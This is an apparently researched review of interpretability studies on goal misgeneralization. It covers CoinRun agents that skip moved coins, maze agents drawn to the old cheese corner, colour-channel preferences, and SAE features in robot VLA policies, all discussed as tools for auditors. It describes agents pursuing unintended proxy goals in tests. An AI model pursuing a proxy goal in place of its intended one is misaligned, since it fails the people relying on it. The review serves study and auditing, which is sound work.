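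Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The effect of so few levels is surprising because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of the available reward in training. The loss would probably have been less than 1%, since such agents run into more than half of the moved coins by accident.

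Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning method and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They found the same fault when the coin was always at the end in training. They then varied the coin's position within a limited stretch of every level. Agents trained with the coin in the last fifth of the level collected coins placed anywhere. The coin's position changed in steps of 10% of the level's length, so "the last fifth" seems to mean three positions, including the end itself. If so, the coin was before the end in about two thirds of these training levels.

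Small displacements in most levels and large displacements in a few levels both worked. An auditor should therefore ask whether any training levels separated the intended goal from its likely substitutes, as well as how many levels there were.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still collects it whenever the coin lies on its route. To interpret a success rate on moved coins, we need to know how often this happens.

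Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin at the end of each level, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's success rate alone doesn't show that it was going for the coin.

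| Agent | Moved coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The last two agents used ACE, a proprietary method that the study set out to demonstrate. ACE collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without reward information. It then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. One agent pursued the average of the two. The other pursued the coin, which a person had picked as the right goal after looking at an example image for each.

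If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, chance could account for only about 0.6 of the 3.63 percentage points between it and the standard agent. But the difference doesn't show that the standard agent was looking for coins, because an agent that moves at random dies or gets stuck more often and so passes fewer coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this explanation.

The choice of baseline also affects their claim that ACE improved on the standard agent more than fourfold. They subtracted 55.50 from both scores, which left 16.20 for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. If a skilled agent that could not see coins would collect 58%, the results would be 13.70 and 1.13, a twelvefold improvement. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the baseline, the plain scores are more informative.

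A better baseline is the same agent on the same levels with the coin invisible. The agent keeps its skill at avoiding hazards, so any difference in the number of coins collected comes from seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues made this comparison for their original agent and found nearly identical rewards. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, so their baseline differs from Armstrong and colleagues'. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. Seeing the coin may therefore have had a small effect on the agent's route, so saying that it ignores the coin is a slight simplification.

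Armstrong and colleagues also show the standard agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall while a coin is visible behind the agent. This is weaker evidence than the agent running past a coin that lies ahead, because coins never appeared on the left of the screen in training.

### The maps before and after the move

On ordinary levels, the attribution maps in *Understanding RL Vision* generally gave the coin a positive share of the value function, and one feature clearly detected coins. Langosco, Koch and their colleagues ran the published network in their version of the game, where the coin had been moved. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end, unless it ran into the coin by accident.

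The map is consistent with the agent's behaviour. It explained the value function, and the policy's actions need not depend on that function. It also came from levels where the coin and a long wall always appeared together, so the coin's share of the credit could not show what would happen when they were separated, as in the earlier example.

The researchers then applied the same mapping tools to levels with moved coins, where the coin generally no longer had a positive share. They also repeated the feature search on frames from these levels and found several features, rather than one, whose strongest examples contained many coins, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None of these features seemed to detect coins regardless of what was around them. The researchers considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

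They got a clearer result by following the value estimate through a single episode. The estimate may have risen a little when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the wall at the far right.

### Hilton's replies

Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections concerned what the new maps showed about the network.

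One problem was that the test changed two things at once, moving the coin and removing the speed squares. The published network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which has two speed squares, but the game with moved coins was based on a later version from the Procgen collection, which has none. This matters for the coin feature in particular because it also responds to the speed square. Hilton pointed out that weights were available for networks trained on both versions, so it would be possible to test each change separately.

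He also questioned the choice of directions. The researchers had used the frames with moved coins both to select the most important directions in activation space and to calculate their shares. If the coin direction mattered less in these frames, the factorization might have left it out. It would be fairer to find the directions on ordinary levels, keep them fixed, and measure their shares on the altered levels.

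Even with fixed directions, the coin's share could shrink for two reasons, because a share is an activation multiplied by its average gradient. Suppose the share falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5. The activation might be a quarter of its usual value, meaning the early layers respond less to the coin. Or the activation might be unchanged and the gradient a quarter as large, meaning the later layers make less use of the same response. The map would look the same in either case, or if both had halved. Hilton expected a mixture, and recording the activation at the coin's position would show how much each contributed.

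His last point was that the example images show only the strongest responses, so a feature with a small weight on coins may have coins in most of its examples. He had seen this in his own study, where one feature's examples all contained buzzsaws although the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Finding coins in the examples for several features therefore doesn't establish that the network had several coin detectors. To check, we would have to sample weaker responses too.

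Nobody appears to have published any of these four checks on this network. A single experiment could cover most of them. It would use the original version of the game with its speed squares, keep the coin direction found on ordinary levels, and place coins at the end and in the middle, with and without a wall beside them. The researchers would record both the activation and the share at each coin. Testing the wall is useful because the false coin that Hilton and colleagues found was a background shape next to a wall. The "coin" feature may have responded partly to the combination of a coin and a wall, which would explain why it seemed to disappear when the coin moved.

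The version mismatch doesn't affect the later study by Langosco and colleagues, who trained and tested their own network on games based on Procgen. They compared the network's average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The coin therefore had almost no effect on their network's value function even without the mismatch, but this doesn't explain why the map of Hilton's network changed.

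They also made gradient maps of the same value function. The wall at the end was at least as prominent as the coin, which was highlighted only occasionally. The maps sometimes gave buzzsaws a positive sign, so the researchers looked only at the strength of the effects. They concluded that they could not rule out some role for the coin from the maps alone. Comparing images with and without the coin was more informative because it directly measured the coin's effect on the value estimate.

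### An agent that could ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of the coin in another CoinRun agent. They trained this agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin moved elsewhere. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At any step it could ask for help, and the expert would choose its next move. Ideally, it would ask as soon as a coin appeared in an unusual place.

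They first had the agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. It collected more coins than it did without help, but it mostly asked after reaching the far wall, when it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. The researchers suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended at the wall, so the agent never learned what to do after reaching it.

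The researchers then used an anomaly detector, trained on ordinary play, to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. In one version, the detector's input was the activations of the agent's last layer before the output. This worked better than relying on action probabilities, but the requests for help did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. Asking at random moments worked about as well, probably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

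To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, each helper selected either the agent or the expert to act. One received the screen image, and the other only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer.

| Helper's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
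| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The helper with the screen image asked for help when the coin was visible. The other tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Asking near ledges worked well without any information about the coin because, in many of the levels, the coin lay on a ledge where a badly judged jump could carry the character over it. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

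That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Training rewarded the helper for collecting coins, not for reporting whether one was there. If the activations carried only weak or awkwardly encoded information about the coin, the helper might have learned to rely on ledges because they were easier to use. A more direct test would be to train a probe for the coin on the same activations. Probing earlier layers too would show whether the network had detected the coin and then discarded the information.

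### Whether the findings conflict

Hilton and colleagues found a clear coin feature and Trinh and colleagues found no sign of the coin, but the two groups examined different layers of different networks, using different methods.

| Evidence | Network and game | What the researchers examined | Result for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding RL Vision* | Five convolutional layers; original game, coin at the end | Effect of the third convolutional layer on the value function | One clear coin feature, usually with a positive share |
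| Follow-up maps | The same published network; Procgen-based game, coin moved | The same effect, with newly selected directions | No clean coin feature, and generally no positive share |
| Langosco and colleagues | A deeper network; Procgen-based game | Value estimates with and without the coin, and gradient maps | No discernible effect on value; wall at least as prominent |
| Trinh and colleagues | A separately trained agent; Procgen-based game, coin moved | Requests by a helper reading the penultimate layer | Requests did not follow the coin |

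A network can detect a coin in its third convolutional layer and lose that information before its penultimate layer, because training doesn't require it to keep information that the outputs don't need. The difference in layers might therefore be enough to explain why the first and last results disagree.

This explanation is incomplete, however. In Hilton's network, the policy and the value function both take the penultimate layer as input, so if the coin raised the value estimate on ordinary levels, it must have changed something in that layer. A probe there might then find the coin, or at least a general signal that the end was near. Trinh and colleagues' agent may have made less use of the coin. Training could have caused this difference, because a network can estimate success at the end of an ordinary level from the coin, the wall or both. Hilton's network also trained for around 2 billion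 steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues' networks.

Only the first two results concern the same network, and they differ in the position of the coin, the version of the game and the directions selected. Calling the findings inconsistent would be premature until someone has examined one network at several layers, with the coin in both its usual place and a new one.

### What the training levels could have told an auditor

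Suppose an auditor had received Hilton's agent before anyone moved the coin, with permission to test it only on ordinary levels. The agent completes almost all of them. To see how much this says about its goal, we can compare how probable its behaviour is under each explanation:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | heads for the coin) / P(behaviour | runs right)

If both goals produce the same actions on ordinary levels, the two probabilities are equal and the odds do not change, even after ten thousand successful levels. Real agents with different goals might approach the coin slightly differently, but the auditor would need to know what differences to expect.

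The maps would also have shown the auditor that the network had a feature for coins, that this feature responded near the end of the level, and that it tended to raise the value estimate. But they would not have justified concluding that the agent's goal was the coin. Hilton and colleagues did not claim that it was, and they warned that coins and long walls always appear together. That warning would have given an auditor a specific reason to ask for a level with the coin and the wall apart.

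An auditor could also have hidden the coin without moving it. If the agent still reached the end and collected the invisible coin, this would show that it did not need to see the coin to succeed, but not what its goal was, because an agent looking for the coin might also keep running right until it found one. Hilton and colleagues did not report removing the coin feature from the network, but the result would be ambiguous for the same reason.

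Auditors might eventually be able to forecast an agent's goal from its training history. Brown and Young do this for their maze agents by simulating how a few numbers representing an agent's preferences would change under its training rewards. Their forecasts were accurate, even for kinds of training they had not used to fit the method. But they fitted it to the choices many similar agents made in shifted tests, and an auditor of a single new agent would not have that data.

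The auditor could therefore have reported, from the training levels alone, that the agent was competent, that its network responded to coins, and that the evidence could not show whether its goal was to reach the coin or to run right. The useful recommendation would have been to move the coin before deployment.

### What looking inside adds once the coin can move

An auditor who can move the coin can establish the main fault just by watching the agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal reason for relying on this kind of test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, a person who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

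They apply this idea to the CoinRun agents by considering a coin placed directly in front of the character. The standard agent continues towards the end, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions collects the coin and no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that a full test would have to consider combinations of outcomes, which is impractical. Strictly, the test shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the standard agent's behaviour.

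If the program guaranteed the reward without changing the screen, an agent with no memory could not respond, whatever its goal. It can respond only to a guarantee that it can see and recognise. An agent that doesn't react to a moved coin may have a goal that doesn't involve coins, or it may only recognise coins in their usual surroundings.

Looking inside the agent can help distinguish these cases. The auditor would take a coin feature found on ordinary levels, measure its response to moved coins, and compare the agent's routes when the coin is visible and when it is invisible.

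| Response to the moved coin | Effect of seeing the coin on the route | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Agent goes to the coin | The agent detects the coin and goes for it |
| Normal | Little or none | The agent detects the coin but the policy makes little use of it |
| Weak | Little or none | Detection depends on the coin's place or surroundings, or the auditor has the wrong feature |
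| Weak | Agent goes to the coin | The network detects the coin in some other way |

The agent fails the test in the same way in the second and third rows, and no one should deploy it to collect coins in either case. The difference between the rows matters when the developer retrains the agent and claims to have fixed it. If the original detector responded only to coins beside a wall, the retrained agent might still miss coins in the open, even if it did well on average. An auditor who knew about the detector's limitation would know to test those coins separately.

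## Maze agents: where the goal is represented and which property of it counts

The CoinRun agent generally ignored coins in new places and ran to the end of the level. A maze-running mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained is harder to describe, because when its cheese is in a new place, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to where the cheese used to be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched the mouse's network for what steers it towards the cheese.

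The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs one of five actions: move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The mouse starts in the bottom left of a maze up to 25 squares wide. In training, the cheese was always on a random free square in the top-right 5 by 5 corner, and reaching it earned the only reward. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere.

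Even in training, the corner was an imperfect substitute for the cheese, because a mouse that went to the top-right square and stayed there would usually have missed it. Langosco and colleagues trained other networks with smaller and larger cheese regions. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, but they still used the old location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

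### Predicting the choice from the maze

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. Mini and colleagues define the decision square as the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. They recorded the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

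To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two. The regression was right in 82.4% of the mazes they had held back for testing. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of the three distances grew.

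The choice therefore depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. However, the regression predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, and in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most to the prediction. Accuracy falls to 75.9% without it, while dropping either of the other two distances lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Those two are closely correlated, so each can largely replace the other. An efficient mouse would respond only to the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues suspect that this mouse also responds to the straight-line distance, so that cheese just behind a wall attracts it more than the number of steps would justify.

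The evidence that straight-line distance from the decision square matters is mixed. The researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks, whose training regions ranged from 3 to 15 squares wide. The weights on steps and on distance from the corner were negative for all 13. The weight on straight-line distance was negative for nine networks, zero for three and positive for one.

An auditor could learn this much without examining the network's internals, and it is already enough to predict where the mouse is most likely to fail.

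### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, or about one and a half squares of the largest maze in each direction. They moved the cheese around and identified, by eye, 11 channels whose high activations moved with it.

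A channel could follow the cheese without affecting the mouse, so they tested the 11 channels by resampling:

1. Run the network on a maze and record its most probable action at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze, the donor, and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but with the donor's activations in those channels, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

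If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor maze with different walls but its cheese in the same place should change nothing, and one with its cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

Over 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels affect the action through the position of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

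The 40% is harder to interpret because the donor's cheese may lie in the same direction from the decision square as the real cheese, in which case even a perfect signal would not change the action. We would need to know how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves to the donor's position. This would give us a baseline, as invisible buzzsaws did for the CoinRun edit.

Mini and colleagues also resampled 11 other randomly chosen channels. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

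| Channels resampled | Donor's cheese in the same place | Donor's cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the donor's cheese mattered for the cheese-tracking channels but made little difference for the others. Even when the cheese was in the same place, though, replacing the cheese-tracking channels' activations disturbed the policy more than replacing those of random channels. These results are somewhat weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on actions. Averaging over the whole maze also dilutes any change at the one square where the mouse has to choose.

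### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Resampling replaces whole channels, but Mini and colleagues next changed a single activation in channel 55, setting it to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the altered activation's position, sometimes ignoring real cheese. It was harder to send the mouse to places far from the path from its starting point to the top-right corner. When the edit failed, the mouse tended to go to the old cheese location.

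To measure the effect, they calculated how probable each step of the direct path to a target was and took the geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps and p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the right action at each one. They removed the cheese, targeted every free square in turn, and averaged the results. In mazes 13 squares wide, the edit to channel 55 gave 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695.

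These are typical probabilities per step, not the chance of arriving. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), or about 2.6% of the time at 0.695. A mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn back and arrive later.

Putting real cheese on the target square drew the mouse there more reliably than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also seeks cheese in ways they did not identify. That is likely, but setting one activation per channel by hand may also give a cruder signal than the pattern real cheese produces in the same 11 channels. Resampling those channels' activations from the same maze with cheese on the target square would distinguish the two explanations. If the mouse still went to the target less reliably than it goes to real cheese, the remaining difference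 would have to come from other parts of the network.

The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations more strictly represent where the cheese is, and the later layers make the mouse approach that place. A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to track its location. In another experiment that fits this reading, they recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse moved through the maze. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. The same difference worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, so subtracting it seems to remove the sight of cheese at one place, not a general attraction to cheese.

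### The goal that the search did not find

The 11 channels follow the cheese, resampling them changes the action, and a single activation can lead the mouse across the maze. These results show that the network seeks cheese, but they don't reveal that it also goes to the corner in many mazes. An auditor who found the channels without ever watching the mouse in a shifted test could therefore report that the network has the intended goal and miss the corner-seeking.

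The search could not have revealed a pull towards the corner, because every step depended on moving the cheese. The corner never moves, so a channel that drew the mouse towards it would look much the same wherever the cheese was. There might not even be a corner detector to find, since the later layers could favour moving up and to the right without responding to any object. Evidence that the agent pursues cheese would count against a second goal only if cheese explained everything the agent does, and the behavioural figures had already shown that it does not.

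Mini and colleagues did not find a circuit for the corner goal, but they were able to strengthen the goal. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right in mazes where it can get closer to the true corner. Turner, another co-author, therefore opened a path to the true corner in one maze, recorded how the activations changed, and added that change to the network's activations in other mazes. The mouse then went to the corner more often. Subtracting the change did not make it go there less often, and Turner says he doesn't know why. An auditor would therefore have no tool for removing the corner goal.

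*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives partial evidence from the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels seem to represent directions. When channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, wherever the cheese was. Right was the way to the cheese in 98% of these cases when the cheese was in the training region, but in only 33% when it was elsewhere. In nearly all the rest of the cases with cheese elsewhere, right was the way to the corner. Decision squares tend to be farther from the cheese when it is outside the training region, which may account for some of the difference.

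In ordinary mazes, "cheese to the right" would be an almost perfectly accurate label for this channel. Both goals seem to use the same channel, so there may be no separate corner circuit at this depth.

The study also switched off a matching channel for "up", number 121, in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% with the channel on. The result confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and almost anything that discouraged it from going up would help it reach cheese at the bottom right.

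Other agents may not have channels for particular objects. The key-collecting agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* uses the same channels for three keys and a gem, and the strength of the activations indicates which one it is pursuing. Sparse autoencoders trained on its layers showed the same pattern, rather than a separate feature for each object. In a maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. An auditor who searched this network for a "gem channel" might have found none, and would have learned little about the agent's goals from its absence.

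A simple way to look for a second goal is to remove the intended one and see where the agent goes. In mazes without cheese, the mouse's most probable paths lead towards the top right. This result is ambiguous, because a mouse that pursued only cheese might reasonably search where cheese had always been. Mazes where the cheese is visible but the mouse does not go to it provide better evidence.

However, cheese that is visible in the full-size maze may not be visible to the network. The program draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, which leaves each square two or three pixels wide in the largest mazes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined 100 levels of a version with other objects and found that the shrinking had completely erased a thin line in about half of them and a gem in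 about 20%. The paper gives no figure for cheese, but an agent can't be said to ignore an object that is missing from its image.

### Colour, shape or colour channel

Even if an auditor knows which object an agent seeks, the agent may be following only one of that object's properties. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. The agent seemed to have learned to seek the line's color rather than its shape.

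The vanishing lines weaken that result, since the gem was often the only object the mouse could see. The gem and the original line were also slightly different yellows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a cleaner version, with mazes 5 squares wide, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. They trained more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 whose members differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent played 1,000 test mazes for every pair of objects.

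They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference. A competent agent needed about 4 steps and a random one 96, so the step count helps distinguish agents with a different preference from agents that navigate poorly.

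Most agents in the first group, which was trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds, strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as Langosco and colleagues had found. But many chose the line when it was green. If the agents had simply prioritised colour over shape, changing the line from red to green should not have mattered.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. The network receives three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent trained on a yellow line can therefore find it through the red grid, the green grid or both, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. On a black background, the choice determines what the agent can see in a test:

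| Objects in the test | Visible in the red grid | Visible in the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem and red line | Both | Gem only |
| Yellow gem and green line | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that follows a single rule can seem to follow colour in one test and shape in another. For example, an agent might look for lines in the green channel of the image and settle for any other object there if it finds none. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it takes the gem because the red line doesn't appear in the green channel, and an observer concludes that it follows colour. If the line is green instead, the agent takes the line, and the observer concludes that it follows shape.

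Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this account by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents that had a preference split roughly evenly between the two, although all the agents were trained the same way. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected from the table. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

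That account leaves much unexplained, and one result fits it badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected them to agree. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, even though the yellow line looks exactly like the red one in the red grid. Perhaps some agents had also learned to avoid anything green. In a related test, agents trained on a red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and the researchers suggest the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls. Nobody has tested whether avoiding green explains the split.

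Brown and Young found that 108 maze agents pursued objects with the shape of their training goal more than objects with its colour, so pixel-based agents do not favour colour in general. Their images had about 16 pixels per maze square, which made shapes much easier to make out than in the original large mazes, and none of their training goals mixed two colour channels as yellow does. Either difference could have contributed to the preference for shape. They also found that agents trained on a second goal still favoured properties of the first. A developer who retrains an agent to follow shape should therefore test whether it is still drawn to colour.

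The same question applies to the 11 cheese-tracking channels. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese but do not report changing its colour or shape, so the channels might respond to any small yellow patch. An auditor could test this by placing other yellow objects in the maze, then cheese in other colours, and recording the channels' response and the mouse's route. Some of those colours, such as red, should share only one grid with the original, because a person would not think of red as part of yellow.

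These tests have to use the network the developer intends to deploy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed, and found only one competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 has this preference, someone who tested 100 retrained copies would have about an 82% chance of missing it.

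## Locating features in the camera images of robot policies

An auditor can overlay the activations of the maze agent's cheese-tracking channels on the maze because each position in a convolutional layer depends on a fixed window of the image. A VLA policy has no such windows, because its transformer passes information between distant parts of the image. A feature active over a bowl may therefore be responding to something on the other side of the table.

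### Patches, words and actions in one sequence

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone, a model already trained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movement by refining random numbers in ten steps, using what the backbone has stored. The backbone has slots for three camera images and divides each image into 256 patches. If these form a 16 by 16 grid, each patch covers about 0.4% of the image. The 768 patch tokens share a sequence with about 20 text tokens, and each token is a vector of 2,048 numbers.

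OpenVLA's language model reads the image patches and words, then outputs each action as seven more tokens with 256 possible values each, as Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. OpenVLA has no separate action network.

In both policies, information moves between tokens by attention. Leaving out some details, each layer replaces the vector x_p at position p with

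x_p′ = x_p + Σ_q a_pq M x_q

where q runs over the positions that p can draw on, M is a learned matrix, and the weights a_pq are positive and sum to 1. The network calculates the weights afresh for each input. A feature with direction d then has the strength

d·x_p′ = d·x_p + Σ_q a_pq (d·M x_q)

Suppose p is a patch of bare table, where d·x_p is 0.1, and q is a distant patch that contains a bowl, where d·M x_q is 4. If a_pq is 0.5 and the other patches add nothing, the feature's strength at p is 0.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.1. A heatmap would be bright over the bare table, although 2.0 of the 2.1 came from the patch with the bowl.

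Choosing an early layer doesn't avoid this, because the encoder that turns the image into tokens is usually a transformer too and has already mixed information from different patches. In π0.5's backbone, patches and words can also attend to each other, so a patch feature could depend on whether the instruction mentions the bowl. This can't happen in OpenVLA, where each token can attend only to earlier ones and the patches come before the words.

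Swann and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that was never active on the camera tokens but was active on nouns in the instruction. On the words "black" and "pot", it peaked when the wrist camera was over the pot. The words stay the same throughout an episode, so the variation must have come from other tokens, probably image patches, though the sequence also contains the robot's own position. An auditor who searched only the image patches for a pot feature would have missed this one.

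### Covering parts of the image

To find out which pixels a patch feature depends on, an auditor can cover part of the image and run the policy again. If f_p(I) is the feature's strength at patch p for image I, and I∖R is the same image with region R covered, the effect of the region is

D(p, R) = f_p(I) − f_p(I∖R)

Covering each of the 256 patches in turn takes 256 extra runs per camera image. Covering four-by-four blocks of patches takes only 16, which is enough for a first look. OpenVLA acts on the current frame and instruction alone, so information about the covered object can't carry over from earlier frames.

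| Cover the active patch | Cover the object elsewhere | Likely source of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weakens | No change | The active patch |
| No change | Feature weakens | The object elsewhere in the image |
| Feature weakens | Feature weakens | Both places together |
| No change | No change | Either place alone is enough, or the source is another region, another camera or the text |

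In the last case, the auditor should cover both places at once, then blank out the other cameras, then change the instruction.

As in the Atari tests, the network may respond to the covering itself. In a simulator, it is better to delete the object and redraw the scene. With real images, the auditor can paint background over the object and compare the effect with that of painting over an equally large area elsewhere. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, a feature can also disappear because the covering strengthened a different one. The auditor can check for this by recording the feature's strength before the cut-off.

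The auditor still has to change the activations themselves to find out whether the action depends on the feature. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does this by injecting activations recorded in another episode.

### Averaging a frame or keeping every token

The auditor first needs features that have a position in the image, and many robot SAEs don't provide them. Swann and colleagues averaged all of a layer's tokens into one vector per frame and trained their main SAEs on these averages. They argue that a frame is the natural unit for studying behaviour and that a single patch carries little meaning. They also wanted to save storage. Their sample of 2,000 episodes has 567,088 frames, so keeping 768 tokens of 2,048 numbers for every frame, at four bytes per number, would take about 3.6 terabytes for a single layer. The averages take less than 5 gigabytes.

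The average x̄ = (1/N) Σ_p x_p is the same whatever order the tokens come in, so it discards location. It also dilutes small objects: a bowl that fills 8 of 789 tokens contributes about 1% of the tokens averaged. One strongly active patch can look the same in the average as a hundred weakly active ones.

An auditor who can rerun the policy can recover part of the location. If the SAE detects a feature with weights w, then

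w·x̄ = (1/N) Σ_p w·x_p

so each token has an exact share of the total before any cut-off. (Swann and colleagues' SAE also centres and rescales each average, but the same division works once the scale for that frame is known.) A map of these shares would show which tokens contributed, though the auditor would still have to cover parts of the image to learn which pixels mattered. A direction fitted to averages may also mean little at a single patch. Swann and colleagues report no such maps. They did try averaging each camera's patches separately and keeping every word, which is how they found the "pot" feature. That places a feature in one camera but not within its image, and they found the resulting features harder to interpret than the fully averaged ones.

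Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate. Their method, MIND, trains one SAE on the vectors from all positions, except for two tokens in OpenVLA with unusually long vectors. The simulator labels the object in each patch, so they could look for features that are active where a particular object is. Some objects tend to stay in the same part of the image, and a feature that responded only to that area would often match the object. They therefore compared each feature with a prediction based only on the patch's position. In π0.5, the basket and robot-arm features both had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for position alone.

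This is good evidence that these features respond at the object. But precision is only the share of active patches that contain the object. The naming rule accepts a feature that is active on as little as 5% of the patches where the object appears, so the feature may outline the basket poorly. Ahmed and colleagues don't report covering the basket, so the pixels that cause the response are also unconfirmed.

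Most of MIND's other features are not tied to a location in the image. It finds features for facts such as "bowl grasped" at the last word of the instruction or the first action position, and features for planned movements at the action positions. On a real robot putting a pot on a stove, 122 features at image patches also passed the naming test for facts about the whole frame, but so did 78 random directions. An auditor should therefore ask for a comparison with random directions before accepting such a name.

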